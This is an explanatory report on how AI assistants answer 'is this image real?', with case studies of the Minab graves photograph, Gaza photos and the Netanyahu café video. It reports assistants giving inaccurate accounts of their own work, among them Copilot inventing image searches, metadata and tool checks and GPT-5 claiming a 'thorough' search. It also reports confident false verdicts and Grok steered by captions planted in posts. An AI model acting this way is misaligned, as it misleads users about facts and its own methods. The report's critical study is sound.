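# Asking AI assistants whether images and videos are real: how the answers go wrong and what relying on them costs

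## What an assistant does when asked whether a picture is real

Many people who doubt a photograph or clip now show it to a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot and ask whether it is real. These assistants run on vision-language models, AI models that take in images and text together and answer in text. The assistant gives an authenticity judgment, an answer to whether the picture is an unaltered recording of what its poster presents it as. The companies disagree about how suitable their products are for this. Microsoft's *Search by image with AI* (2026) lists "fact-checking photos" among the uses of Copilot. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for Claude, warns that Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated" and tells users not to rely on it to detect fakes.

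In September 2026, the morning after a White House state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, a photograph circulated in which Elon Musk seemed to be balancing cutlery on his finger at the table. Someone had made it by altering a photograph that Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images, and the original was easy to find online. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, whether the picture was real. Grok replied, "Yes, the photo is real," and gave the date, the hosts and the room. When Novak pressed it, Grok answered that it was sure, because the people, clothing and room "all line up with the documented event". ChatGPT and Gemini both called the picture fake, and Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence either way.

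### Three questions in one

"Is this real?" combines three questions: whether someone generated or altered the file, whether the caption correctly gives the people, place and time, and whether the event happened. Grok was confident because the dinner had taken place and Musk had attended it, but neither fact shows whether somebody edited the picture. A forgery made from a real news photograph already matches a documented event.

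Assistants also give wrong answers about genuine photographs with false captions. In June 2026 a picture of a jammed motorway spread on Facebook as the "exodus" from Russian-occupied Crimea, where fuel was running short. *Image of queueing traffic does not show people leaving Crimea* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced the picture to a video that an Armenian news outlet had posted on 19 April, of traffic stuck behind the prime minister's motorcade. The picture was genuine and the caption was false, but there were real reports of huge queues on the bridge out of Crimea, so either a plain yes or a plain no would mislead somebody. When Full Fact put the claim to several assistants, Grok confirmed the Crimean caption, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the picture at the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

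An AI-made picture can also depict something true. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,174 images around this point, 8,647 for training models and 1,527 for testing them. Some of the images they label "supported" are synthetic pictures of situations that reliable sources document. They sort the errors in the false images into three types, none of which depends on how the picture was made: the event or relation never took place, a visible detail is wrong, or the content appears outside its true context.

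### Four kinds of evidence

An assistant may examine the pixels, search the web, check for watermarks or metadata, and consider the text around the picture.

An assistant can look at any image a user uploads. Anthropic explains that Claude's system shrinks large images (to at most 2,576 pixels on the long side for recent models) and cuts them into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, which the model takes in as units alongside the words. This can remove some of the fine detail that might reveal an edit. The remaining detail may still be enough to identify a bad fake. Gemini, for example, rejected the dinner photograph, citing a fork and spoon that looked warped and fused. Finding no such flaw is much weaker evidence that an image is real, since a good generator may leave none. Looking at an image also doesn't give a model any memory of having generated it. The AFP reporters Eugenio, Romero and Chopra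 (2025) describe Filipinos who asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a lawmaker. The chatbot failed to recognise the picture as a fabrication, although it had generated the picture itself.

Wang and colleagues had eleven models judge the 1,527 test images without tools. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on true and on false images, ranged from 60% for GLM-4.6V to 76% for GPT-5.5, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 gave sufficient evidence for its verdict on only 3.7% of the images. With search and comparison tools, its accuracy rose only to 78%, but the share of its answers with sufficient evidence rose to 50%. The tools raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy more, from 76% to 82%, and did not raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

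A web search can show whether a picture's caption is true, which examining the picture rarely can. A copy from before the supposed event proves the caption false, and the original of an altered photograph reveals the alteration. Failing to find a copy proves neither that a picture is real nor that it is fake, though assistants have argued otherwise. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports tests that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in 2025, in which GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because a "thorough reverse search" had supposedly not found it at any news agency. The Tow Center gave seven models ten authentic press photographs, and 14 of the 280 answers named the right place, date and photographer. Most of the models searched with a written description of the picture rather than the picture itself. Those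 models are now old, and GPT-5 seemed to run a true image search occasionally even then.

Checking for watermarks and metadata covers fewer cases, but a positive result is much stronger evidence. Gemini can look for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-made media, and for Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID mark means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the picture, and a missing mark means that it did not, though another company's AI might have. The absence of a mark only makes this probable, because repeated alteration can make the mark undetectable, according to the same page. The tools also cover only some companies' products. In October 2026 Google opened a public site, SynthID.com, that recognises output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak (2026),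 in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested it with a picture made by Grok, and it found no mark. Meta and TikTok run their own detectors, which look for output from those companies' products, according to a survey of these tools by EBU Spotlight (2026).

Content Credentials can also be evidence that a picture is real, since camera makers and news organisations attach them to real photographs, but a screenshot does not preserve them. None of these signals can verify a caption. OpenAI warns that a mark does not show how much of a picture its tools generated or edited, or whether it appears in the correct context. Its training video for journalists, OpenAI Academy's *Spot The Fake* (2026), leaves the final verification to reporting.

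An assistant may also use the surrounding text, including the caption, the thread, any words on the image, the user's own question and, on X, Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write and rate. Some of this text is valuable. For example, a note that links to the original photograph can establish what inspecting the pixels cannot. The Digital Forensic Research Lab studied more than 100,000 posts in which X users tagged Grok during the first three days of the Israel–Iran war of June 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Grok drew on Community Notes when users asked for a fact-check, which made its answers more consistent, though it still contradicted itself.

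The caption is often the thing in doubt, but models tend to go along with it. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that vision-language models usually favoured text over the image when the two conflicted, and newer models show the same tendency. In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models the same videos with no claim on screen, with an accurate claim, and with a claim that was wrong about one visible fact. Mean accuracy on questions about the footage was 90.1% with no claim, 98.5% with the accurate one and 51.9% with the false one. Of the answers that were right without a claim, 42.8% switched to the false claim and only 0.6% to some other error, so the models were following the text rather than simply being distracted by it. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant model, switched 23.4% of the time. The questions were about plain visible facts, which should be easier for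 a model to judge than authenticity.

The user's wording can also affect the answer. During the Iran war of 2026, an AI-made video of missiles raining down spread on X. Factnameh found in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when users asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when they asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that "Is this real?" pushes a model to guess beyond what the image shows. Mahadevan recommended narrower requests, such as asking the model to describe only what it can see.

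In every case, the user receives a paragraph of fluent prose, usually with no reliable sign of what evidence it is based on. Novak used Gemini's tools to make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot, and then uploaded it to Gemini. Gemini correctly labeled it "artificially generated or edited", but added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at a Trump golf club in Florida. Novak could find no such photograph. Gemini may well have based the first claim on a watermark check, but it had no evidence for the second, and the two read alike.

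Asking the assistant how it reached its answer does not help much. In the Tow Center's tests, Copilot produced a full provenance report on a photograph of earthquake damage in Myanmar. The report listed searches on three image engines and camera metadata that the uploaded screenshot did not contain. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. CJR describes the checks as invented. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that when models were given wrong captions, roughly 10 to 15% of the outputs reached the correct answer by reasoning that did not match it.

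### How a human verifier works

A professional verifier usually begins with a reverse image search, which matches the picture against indexed copies. For an Associated Press photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Google's reverse image search returned news pages with the exact picture, many with a photo credit. Grok, working from visual clues, gave too much weight to a T-shirt with the words "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

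If no earlier copy turns up, the verifier tries geolocation, which means using signs, buildings, vegetation and terrain to work out where the camera was. Satellite images of that spot then show whether the roads and roofs match the picture, and sometimes whether the damage or the crowd was there on the day. The verifier also contacts the source, which can be the quickest step. Full Fact's *Image of Putin billboard amongst flames and smoke is a digital artwork* is based on a reply from the Telegram user who posted the image, confirming that it was made with Photoshop and AI tools.

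These methods are slow, and a reverse search is useless for a clip that a bystander uploaded a minute ago. Assistants can help in such cases. The investigative group Bellingcat found in 2025 that several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at geolocation, and its researcher Foeke Postma told CJR that they pick up details Postma might miss. But anyone can repeat the steps of a human check. A reader who doubts Full Fact about the traffic jam can open the Armenian video and look at the date.

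### Counting the errors

Tests of authenticity judgments distinguish two errors. A miss is a fake that the judge calls real. A false alarm is a real picture that the judge calls fake. (Grok's answer about the Crimean traffic was neither. The file was genuine and the mistake concerned the caption, so a score built only on misses and false alarms would not register it.)

A single accuracy figure mixes up two things: how well a judge separates real from fake, and which answer the judge leans towards. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, pulls them apart. Treat "fake" as the signal. The hit rate is then the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real pictures that the judge calls fake. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are

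d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell the two apart. A c of zero means no lean, and a negative c means a lean towards "fake".

Suppose an assistant sees 100 fakes and 100 real photographs, and calls 80 of the fakes and 10 of the real ones fake. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22, which indicates a slight lean towards answering "real". The formula fails for perfect scores because z(1) is infinite, so *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count before applying the formula.

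The tool-free results of Wang and colleagues show how much a lean toward one answer can matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 96.5% of the false images but accepted only 28.7% of the true ones, while GLM-4.6V caught 24.4% of the false images and accepted 95.5% of the true ones. If a caught false image counts as a hit, the formulas give similar d′ values, 1.25 for Gemini and 1.00 for GLM, but opposite criteria, −1.19 and +1.19. Gemini rejects most images and GLM accepts most, although the two are about equally able to tell true from false.

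How far to believe a verdict also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items checked. In the example above, half the pictures were fake, and a verdict of "fake" was right 80 times out of 90. If the same assistant, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 pictures of which 50 are fake, it catches 40 of the fakes and wrongly flags 95 real ones. A verdict of "fake" is then right only 40 times out of 135, or about 30%.

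Wrong answers do harm only when people act on them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong; a user with the Getty original open in another tab might still believe Grok. Epistemic dependence, which is more ordinary and often harmless, is believing something on another's word without being able to check the reasons, as most people do with a doctor. Relying on assistants to judge pictures carries three risks. The assistant may be confidently wrong, as Grok was about the dinner. Anyone who can plant text where the assistant will read it has a way to steer its answer. And because a great many people depend on a few systems, one system's mistake can reach all its users at once.

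## The Minab graves photograph: a real image given a false origin

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian sources reported that 165 to 175 people were killed, most of them children. On 2 March the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of a burial ground on X. It shows graves in rows of 20, with more than 60 already dug and dozens more marked out in chalk in front.

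Gemini placed the Minab graves photograph in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake, and Grok placed it in a Jakarta cemetery in 2021. *Incident 1493* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public register of harms involving AI, lists both answers as false claims about an authentic picture. The entry is based on a Guardian report. Both assistants treated the photograph as genuine but rejected a caption that gave the correct place and date. In the traffic jam case, Grok instead accepted a false caption. The mistakes in both cases were about provenance, meaning who made a picture, when and where.

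### How investigators located the graves

The correct answer was easy to find within days. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, ran a reverse image search, which led to Araghchi's post and to a copy that Reuters had published on its website on 2 March with a caption naming Minab. Reuters credited the picture to Iranian sources, so its copy was not independent proof of where it was taken. Alt News therefore also matched another photograph of the burial site, posted by the Iranian embassy in India, to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps.

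Satellites provided evidence that did not depend on the Iranian government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Evidence suggests the deadly blast at an Iranian school* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a state television video of dozens of fresh graves at a cemetery near the school, which the agency verified against satellite imagery. Reuters, in an investigation that also appeared as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, used satellite data to look for every place around Minab where the ground had changed between 28 February and 2 March. This method detects collapsed buildings, fires, floods and landslides over a wide area without anyone having to know where to look. It detected the strikes on the school and the military compound beside it. It also detected a major disturbance at the town cemetery, where the new graves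 lay in rows of 20, as they do in Araghchi's photograph.

A government could easily have put a false caption on an old Indonesian picture, but it would have been harder to arrange for a satellite to record freshly dug ground in the right cemetery on the right dates. Associated Press journalists went to Minab six months later, and *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks* (Vahdat, 2026) describes a section of the cemetery that the town has dedicated to those killed.

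Checks like this depend on satellite companies, which can withhold their images. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that satellite companies restricted access to imagery of the Iran war. One of them, Vantor, denied doing so at the government's request and said it may tighten access during conflicts to prevent misuse.

Locating the photograph did not confirm everything Araghchi wrote above it. He said the graves were for "more than 160 innocent young girls". IranWire, a news site based in London, said the burial images did not appear to be AI-generated but showed far fewer than a hundred graves. Reuters could not independently confirm the death toll, and one later count attributed to the Iranian authorities puts it at around 170, including at least 110 schoolchildren. An accurate reply to "is this real?" would have confirmed the place and the occasion but not the number.

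### Other denials of the same event

People rejected the picture too. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. In India, the lawyer and influencer Shashank Shekhar Jha replied to a politician who had shared it, "This picture is of Indonesia during Covid". Jha's post had more than 600,000 views by the time Alt News checked the claim. The next day Jha posted the same sentence in reply to a different photograph of the cemetery.

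Jha offered no evidence, and Alt News does not link the posts to a chatbot. But Jha's story closely resembles Grok's. Grok may have picked up a claim already circulating on X, Jha may have got it from Grok, or each may have separately confused two similar burial grounds. A user who saw the post and then asked Grok would probably have taken the answer as independent confirmation, even though one may have copied the other.

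Grok also misidentified footage of the school itself. A viral post claimed that a video of crowds outside the ruined building came from the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) confirmed that the footage was authentic, found that video from Peshawar looks entirely different, and reported that Grok had made the same mistake as the post.

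Some suspicion of the photograph was reasonable at first. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state has spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. During the attacks of June 2025, they write, part of the population assumed that the government was inventing or inflating the death toll, until they saw the consequences themselves. A fake image was also being widely shared, which showed people leaning over body bags, supposedly parents in Minab burying their children. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, found the same face repeated on several shrouds and concluded that the picture was AI-made. The earliest account Full Fact found posting it said it had shared the image "symbolically". In Full Fact's own tests, Grok and one Gemini model called this picture real, so someone who asked chatbots about both images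 could have believed the fake funeral picture and rejected the real photograph of the graves.

### Searching with words instead of the picture

The Tow Center's test of August 2025 suggests how an assistant with access to the web can miss a photograph on Reuters's own site. The test had seven models judge ten press photographs: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Only 14 of their 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer, though the Columbia Journalism Review reports that GPT-5 did so just over a quarter of the time. If each model gave 40 answers, GPT-5 supplied about 11 of the 14 correct ones, and the other six models together supplied about three in 240 answers.

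That standard is stricter than most users need. Someone who wants to know whether a caption is true needs the place and date but seldom cares who took the picture, and the models did best on place and worst on photographer. But the pictures were easy to identify. Prominent agencies had published all ten, and a fact-checker with a reverse image search could have answered the questions fairly quickly.

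A reverse image search engine such as TinEye computes a digital fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns, then looks for matching fingerprints in its index. Most of the assistants in the test seemed to work from a written description of the picture instead. They built search queries from the description and used the results to refine the queries until they reached an answer.

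This can work, but Perplexity had only one full success and failed on the other nine pictures. The success was the Associated Press photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. Perplexity picked out a white number plate with the blue band of the European Union, stucco walls with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. From these details it identified the Valencia floods and the date of 30 October, then searched through photographers who had covered the floods until it found the right one, Alberto Saiz.

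Grok identified many of the same details, including the number plate, but because of the "Venice Beach" shirt it narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. It then chose Italy based on the European details, which were good evidence for the correct answer, Spain. The researchers saw errors build on one another like this throughout the test. A model that has wrongly placed an image in Venice then searches for the dates of floods there and the names of people who photographed them.

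A more basic problem is that one description can fit many photographs. Sergey Ponomarev photographed a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, for the New York Times after the September 2023 earthquake. The o4-mini-high model, running in its "Deep Research" mode, which searches for longer, misidentified the photograph as one from the early weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CJR compares Ponomarev's photograph with an Associated Press photograph of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv. The phrase "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both equally well.

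Rows of fresh graves seen from above must be at least as easy to confuse. Suppose 200 photographs on the web fit that description, of which 190 show pandemic cemeteries and earthquake burial grounds and ten are copies of the Minab picture. An assistant that picks one from the description alone will be wrong about the Minab picture 19 times out of 20. A fingerprint search isn't affected by the other 190, because none of them is the same picture.

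Models also have more trouble with photographs of recent events. Most of them mistook Pope Leo XIV for Francis or Benedict XVI in a photograph taken at the Vatican in May 2025, and then gave the wrong date and photographer. CJR's tentative explanation is that the models had been trained on far fewer pictures of Leo. If that is right, the problem would be worse for Minab. The training data of a model answering questions in March 2026 very probably covered the Turkish earthquake and Indonesia's pandemic burials, but almost certainly included nothing about a burial that month. The model could have learned about Minab only from a search or from the user's message, and a search for graves in Jakarta was unlikely to turn up a burial in Iran.

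This is an inference about Gemini and Grok, since the Tow Center tested earlier versions, and Grok may just have repeated what people were posting. Both explanations fit the error, and they could have combined. A rumour about Indonesia could have supplied search terms that turned up real photographs of Indonesian graves.

### When failure to find a copy counts as proof of a fake

When the researchers asked whether each of the ten pictures was real, all seven models labelled at least one as AI-generated. o4-mini-high did worst, labelling six that way, although OpenAI marketed it as especially good at visual reasoning. A common justification was that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5's answer about the Reuters photograph from Gaza added that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in press coverage if it were real.

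This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose that a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and that news outlets have published all the real ones and none of the fakes. If the search finds 95% of the real pictures, then finding nothing raises the probability of a fake from 50% to about 95%. If it finds only 10% of them, finding nothing raises the probability to about 53%, which is barely higher than before the search. The models the Tow Center tested performed much closer to the second case, but GPT-5 called its search "thorough" and drew a conclusion that only the first case would justify.

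Some verdicts changed with the format of the file. A model would label a downloaded copy of the photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the other way round. Both files showed the same scene, so the difference must have come from compression, metadata or chance.

All ten pictures were genuine, so an assistant that answered "real" every time would have had a perfect score on this question. The results show that these models rejected genuine news photographs too readily, but not how well they could tell such photographs from fakes.

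### Checks that never took place

Copilot claimed to have checked the photograph from the Myanmar earthquake using image searches, camera metadata and Shadow Finder, a Bellingcat tool that uses the shadows in a picture to narrow down its location. It also claimed to have looked up the photographer in US Copyright Office records. It then cited the agreement among these methods as confirmation that the picture showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

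An investigator might well use any of these methods, and when several independent methods agree, the result is usually credible. Here the findings agreed only because one model had written them all. The detail made the report more misleading, whereas in a human report it would give the reader more to check and so more reason to trust it.

Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told CJR that in the worst cases the model was "falling back on its general functionality as a linguistic engine". *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, by the Australian Associated Press's fact-checking arm, AAP FactCheck, includes a similar explanation of Grok's mistakes from an academic named Berry. He or she suggested that Grok may repeat fact-checking organisations' common phrases without verifying the facts. Published fact checks typically say where and when a picture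 was actually taken, and by whom. A language model can write in that form whether or not it has found anything, so a phrase like "a cemetery in Jakarta in 2021" can sound researched without having been checked.

Users also could not tell from an answer's tone whether it was right. The models the Tow Center tested were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence did not match how often they were right. They often hedged with "likely" or "appears to be" when they were right, and some were confident when they were wrong. Deep Research and similar modes made the models more willing to answer but not necessarily more accurate.

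Berry would nevertheless choose a deep research mode if forced to use a chatbot, because it gives references that a person can open. Tal Hagin, an open-source intelligence analyst, gave PolitiFact (2026) much the same advice during the Iran war, saying that people should always check the sources a chatbot provides and never rely only on its summary. This fits the Tow Center's results. The longer modes are not more trustworthy in themselves, but a link to a dated news page, unlike an assistant's statement that it has searched TinEye, lets the user settle the question without trusting the assistant. The user does need to open the link, since an earlier Tow Center study, from March 2025, found that Grok-3's search cited news sources inaccurately 94% of the time.

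### Where the models did help

GPT-5 gave fully correct answers more often than the older models, partly because it sometimes appeared to run a true reverse image search and returned links to pages containing the exact photograph. It did this inconsistently and was still often wrong. Its better results still support the diagnosis, since accuracy rose when it searched with the picture itself.

Working from a description is also the right approach when a picture is too new to be in any index. Most of the models in the test could read an out-of-focus sign in a photograph of a "No Kings" protest in Los Angeles in June 2025, which helped them find the exact spot. Caulfield sees a model's reasoning as "just a first draft", useful when it contains a clue that somebody can verify.

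The same wrong answer can therefore be harmless to one person and damaging to another. An investigator who got "Jakarta, 2021" from Grok could have compared the paths, walls and trees in Araghchi's picture with photographs and satellite images of Jakarta's cemeteries, and soon dropped the idea. Someone who wanted to know whether a foreign minister was lying about dead children had no reason to do this, because the answer already looked like the result of such a comparison. Caulfield warned CJR that people without some expertise cannot tell when the model is doing well and when it is "just making stuff up".

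### The photographs from Gaza

Grok had made the same kind of mistake in the summer of 2025, when pictures of malnourished children in Gaza were spreading online. An account with nearly two million followers posted one on X that showed a young girl begging for food. According to the German broadcaster DW, Grok said the picture came from Iraq in 2014, and users then dismissed the picture as a lie.

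AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* looked for the picture that Grok might have confused with this one. Grok had credited a Reuters photographer, and Reuters did photograph Yazidi refugees, members of a religious minority, as they fled in Iraq in 2014. One of Rodi Said's photographs shows a girl of similar age and features to the child in Gaza, and one by Youssef Boudlal shows a girl who vaguely resembles her. None of the photographs matched. This seems to be the same error as in the Moroccan kitchen case, but with a child's face instead of a ceiling.

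Grok also accused the person who posted the picture of misattributing it. It apologised when a user corrected it, but later repeated the false claim. An apology in one conversation does not change the model, so the next person to ask may well get the same error. Grok also wrongly located a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza, by the AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa, in Yemen. According to AFP, people then accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had shared the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

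In these cases, someone who had told the truth was accused of dishonesty because of the assistant's error. The liar's dividend is the benefit that someone gains from dismissing real evidence as fake because fakes are common. An assistant's false answer can increase this benefit, because a person who wants to deny an event can quote a machine that seems impartial. The accused then has to find the original file, the photographer or a satellite image, which takes far longer than asking Grok.

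Alimardani and Rigot argue that this burden falls on the victims, who have to prove that their deaths and their grief are real. People can impose it without a chatbot's help. One of their examples is Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided he was an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles. Ismail spent hours arguing that he existed. The users had relied too heavily on a few embroidered words, much as Grok did with the shirt in Valencia.

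## The Netanyahu café video: a real recording declared a deepfake

In March 2026, Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, posted several videos to show that he was alive. Like Saeed Ismail, he had to persuade people that he was real, though he had far more help. People on X asked Grok whether the videos were real, and Grok said it was "100% sure" that the best known one, filmed in a café, was a deepfake. This was a false alarm, because the video was real. The assistants made a different error with the Minab graves, where they accepted the photograph as genuine but got its origin wrong.

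### The rumour and the videos

*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour to 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. Over the next few days, two American envoys cancelled a trip to Israel, Netanyahu missed a meeting, and the US treasury secretary broke off a television interview because the president wanted to see him. People took each event as a sign that Netanyahu was dead, and one post about the interview drew 8.3 million views. Between 9 and 17 March, the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms.

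On 12 March Netanyahu gave a press conference by video. In a blurry still from it he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, once a common mistake in AI-generated images, and viewers concluded that Israel had faked the video to hide his death. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one post making this claim had nearly five million views. The extra finger was part of his palm, which caught the light, and PolitiFact found nothing odd about his hands in the full recording. Grok gave different answers to different people. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that it called the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers, while Oneindia describes replies in which it said they were an optical illusion.

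Netanyahu posted the café video on 15 March. In it, he collects a coffee at the Sataf, in the hills outside Jerusalem, and an aide tells him that people are saying he is dead. He answers with a pun (in Hebrew slang, being "dead" for something means being crazy about it) and holds up both hands so viewers can count his fingers. When users asked about the video, Grok called it a deepfake, then repeated the verdict and said it was "100% sure". The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that Grok later said Netanyahu had visited a real café and that its earlier answers reflected the clip then in circulation.

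The next day Netanyahu posted a video of himself talking to people outdoors. A ring seemed to vanish from his finger in some frames, probably because of compression, and a Community Note on X labelled the video fake. On 17 March he appeared in a video with Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador. Grok told one user that this was "satirical AI-generated content" and another that it was "authentic real-world footage", citing the natural walking, the shadows on the marble floor and the blinking. NDTV quotes Huckabee's reply: "Sorry Grok. You blew it." The Tribune's *Israel tries and fails to put Netanyahu death rumours to rest* describes how people also doubted a video of 18 March from a military command centre because of its lighting and reflections.

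### The evidence that the café video was real

The best evidence came from outside the video file. The café posted its own photographs and videos of the visit that day. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026), a Reuters report published by CP24, says the agency confirmed the location by comparing the interior with older pictures of the café, and confirmed the date from the café's posts. Tuquero also compared the interior with a video that a design studio posted in September 2025, and found the same beams and pair of shelves.

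The match alone proves little, because a forger could have copied the interior from those older pictures. The café's posts are much stronger evidence, because if the video were fake, the café would have had to take part in the deception. Some viewers thought a screen on the counter showed the year as 2024, but the better copies show 2026.

GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company co-founded by Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, also analysed the video's sound and picture and found no sign of AI. At Chowdhury's request, the human rights organisation WITNESS gave the clip to three independent teams. Some of their tools flagged inconsistent pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. None of the three teams found significant evidence of manipulation.

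V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University told Tuquero that their analysis of the videos gave mixed results, although it confirmed the 2026 date on the screen. One detection tool rated the café clip "96.9 percent AI-generated", while others reached the opposite conclusion. In *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the open-source analyst Tal Hagin offered one reason for such errors. Many detectors look for what is statistically unusual, so a hand in an odd position can be enough to trigger them, and Netanyahu spent part of this clip showing his hands to the camera.

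The forensic evidence therefore suggests that the recording is real, but it is not conclusive by itself. The café's pictures and the Reuters check are nearly conclusive, and a reader can look at the pictures without special software.

### The post that Grok cited

Grok gave its reasons in the two replies that NDTV (2026) reproduces. One reason was that "The original post explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI."

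That post was very probably one in NewsX (2026) from an account called North Korea TV. The account said that unnamed "AI experts" had confirmed that the video came from a new version of AI not yet available to the public. NewsX does not show that Grok's thread began with this post, but Grok's wording follows it closely.

The account's name doesn't show that a North Korean broadcaster ran it. Egypt Independent's *Rumors of deepfakes abound following viral footage* mentions an "unofficial" North Korean channel, perhaps the same one, that had already cast doubt on the press conference. Similar accounts were common at the time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes eight of them in *Pro-Iranian X Accounts Posing as Chinese, Russian, and North Korean* (2026). Two posed as North Korean, and X's labels linked six of the eight to West Asia. In *How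 pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports finding a network of 23 accounts, most of which had changed their names since the war began, often to look like foreign news outlets. It found no proof that a state ran the network. Neither organisation names the account that NewsX shows, so who ran it remains unknown.

Netanyahu had published the video on his own accounts, and North Korea TV had added a caption to a copy. Grok seems to have treated that copy as the source. A human verifier would have looked for the first upload and found the prime minister's account. That would have raised the standard of proof for calling the video fake, though it would not have proved the video real, since governments can publish fakes. Hagin told Chowdhury that showing a video on an official government account to be AI-made takes "a completely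 different level of proof" than doing so for a random TikTok video.

A caption that calls a video fake is evidence only if people write such captions more often about fakes than about real videos. In a week when "Netanyahu is dead" appeared more than 200,000 times, somebody was almost certain to call any video of him fake. The post's claim about unreleased AI was also hard to test, because it would still fit the facts if nobody could name a tool capable of making the video. Hagin answered that the video would have required the most advanced AI model ever built, and that anyone who says Netanyahu's team has such a model needs proof.

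Grok has also repeated false claims about real footage. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes a real video of a fire in Scotland that somebody posted with a caption placing it in Israel. Grok repeated the caption, then labelled a real photograph of the same fire AI-generated in a reply to another user. In October 2025, Grok claimed that MSNBC had passed off footage from 2017 as new. The footage was actually new, and That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) reports that Grok relied on a proposed Community Note that had not passed X's checks.

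The text around a video can also make an answer more accurate. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab's account of its own June 2025 study, includes 312 replies that Grok gave about one AI-made video of a wrecked airport. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance, and its replies became more accurate. A note helps only when it is right, and the one on Netanyahu's outdoor video was wrong.

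Jokes seem to have misled Grok as well. It described the café clip as satire (Gulati, 2026, *Benjamin Netanyahus coffee video under scrutiny, Grok flags possible deepfake*). In the Huckabee video, Netanyahu produces a "punch card" of enemies and says he has erased two names that day, and Grok told a user that the card and the dialogue were fabricated. Both videos do contain jokes, because real politicians joke too and the rumour had given Netanyahu something to joke about, but parodies of politicians are also common online.

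### No news reports, and the other reasons

Another reason given in Grok's answer was that "No real event like this exists or was reported anywhere." A lack of reports was weak evidence on the day of the visit, because a prime minister's stop for coffee is not normally news until his office publicizes it, and the video was the announcement. Reuters reported on it the same day, so Grok either answered before that report was available or failed to find it.

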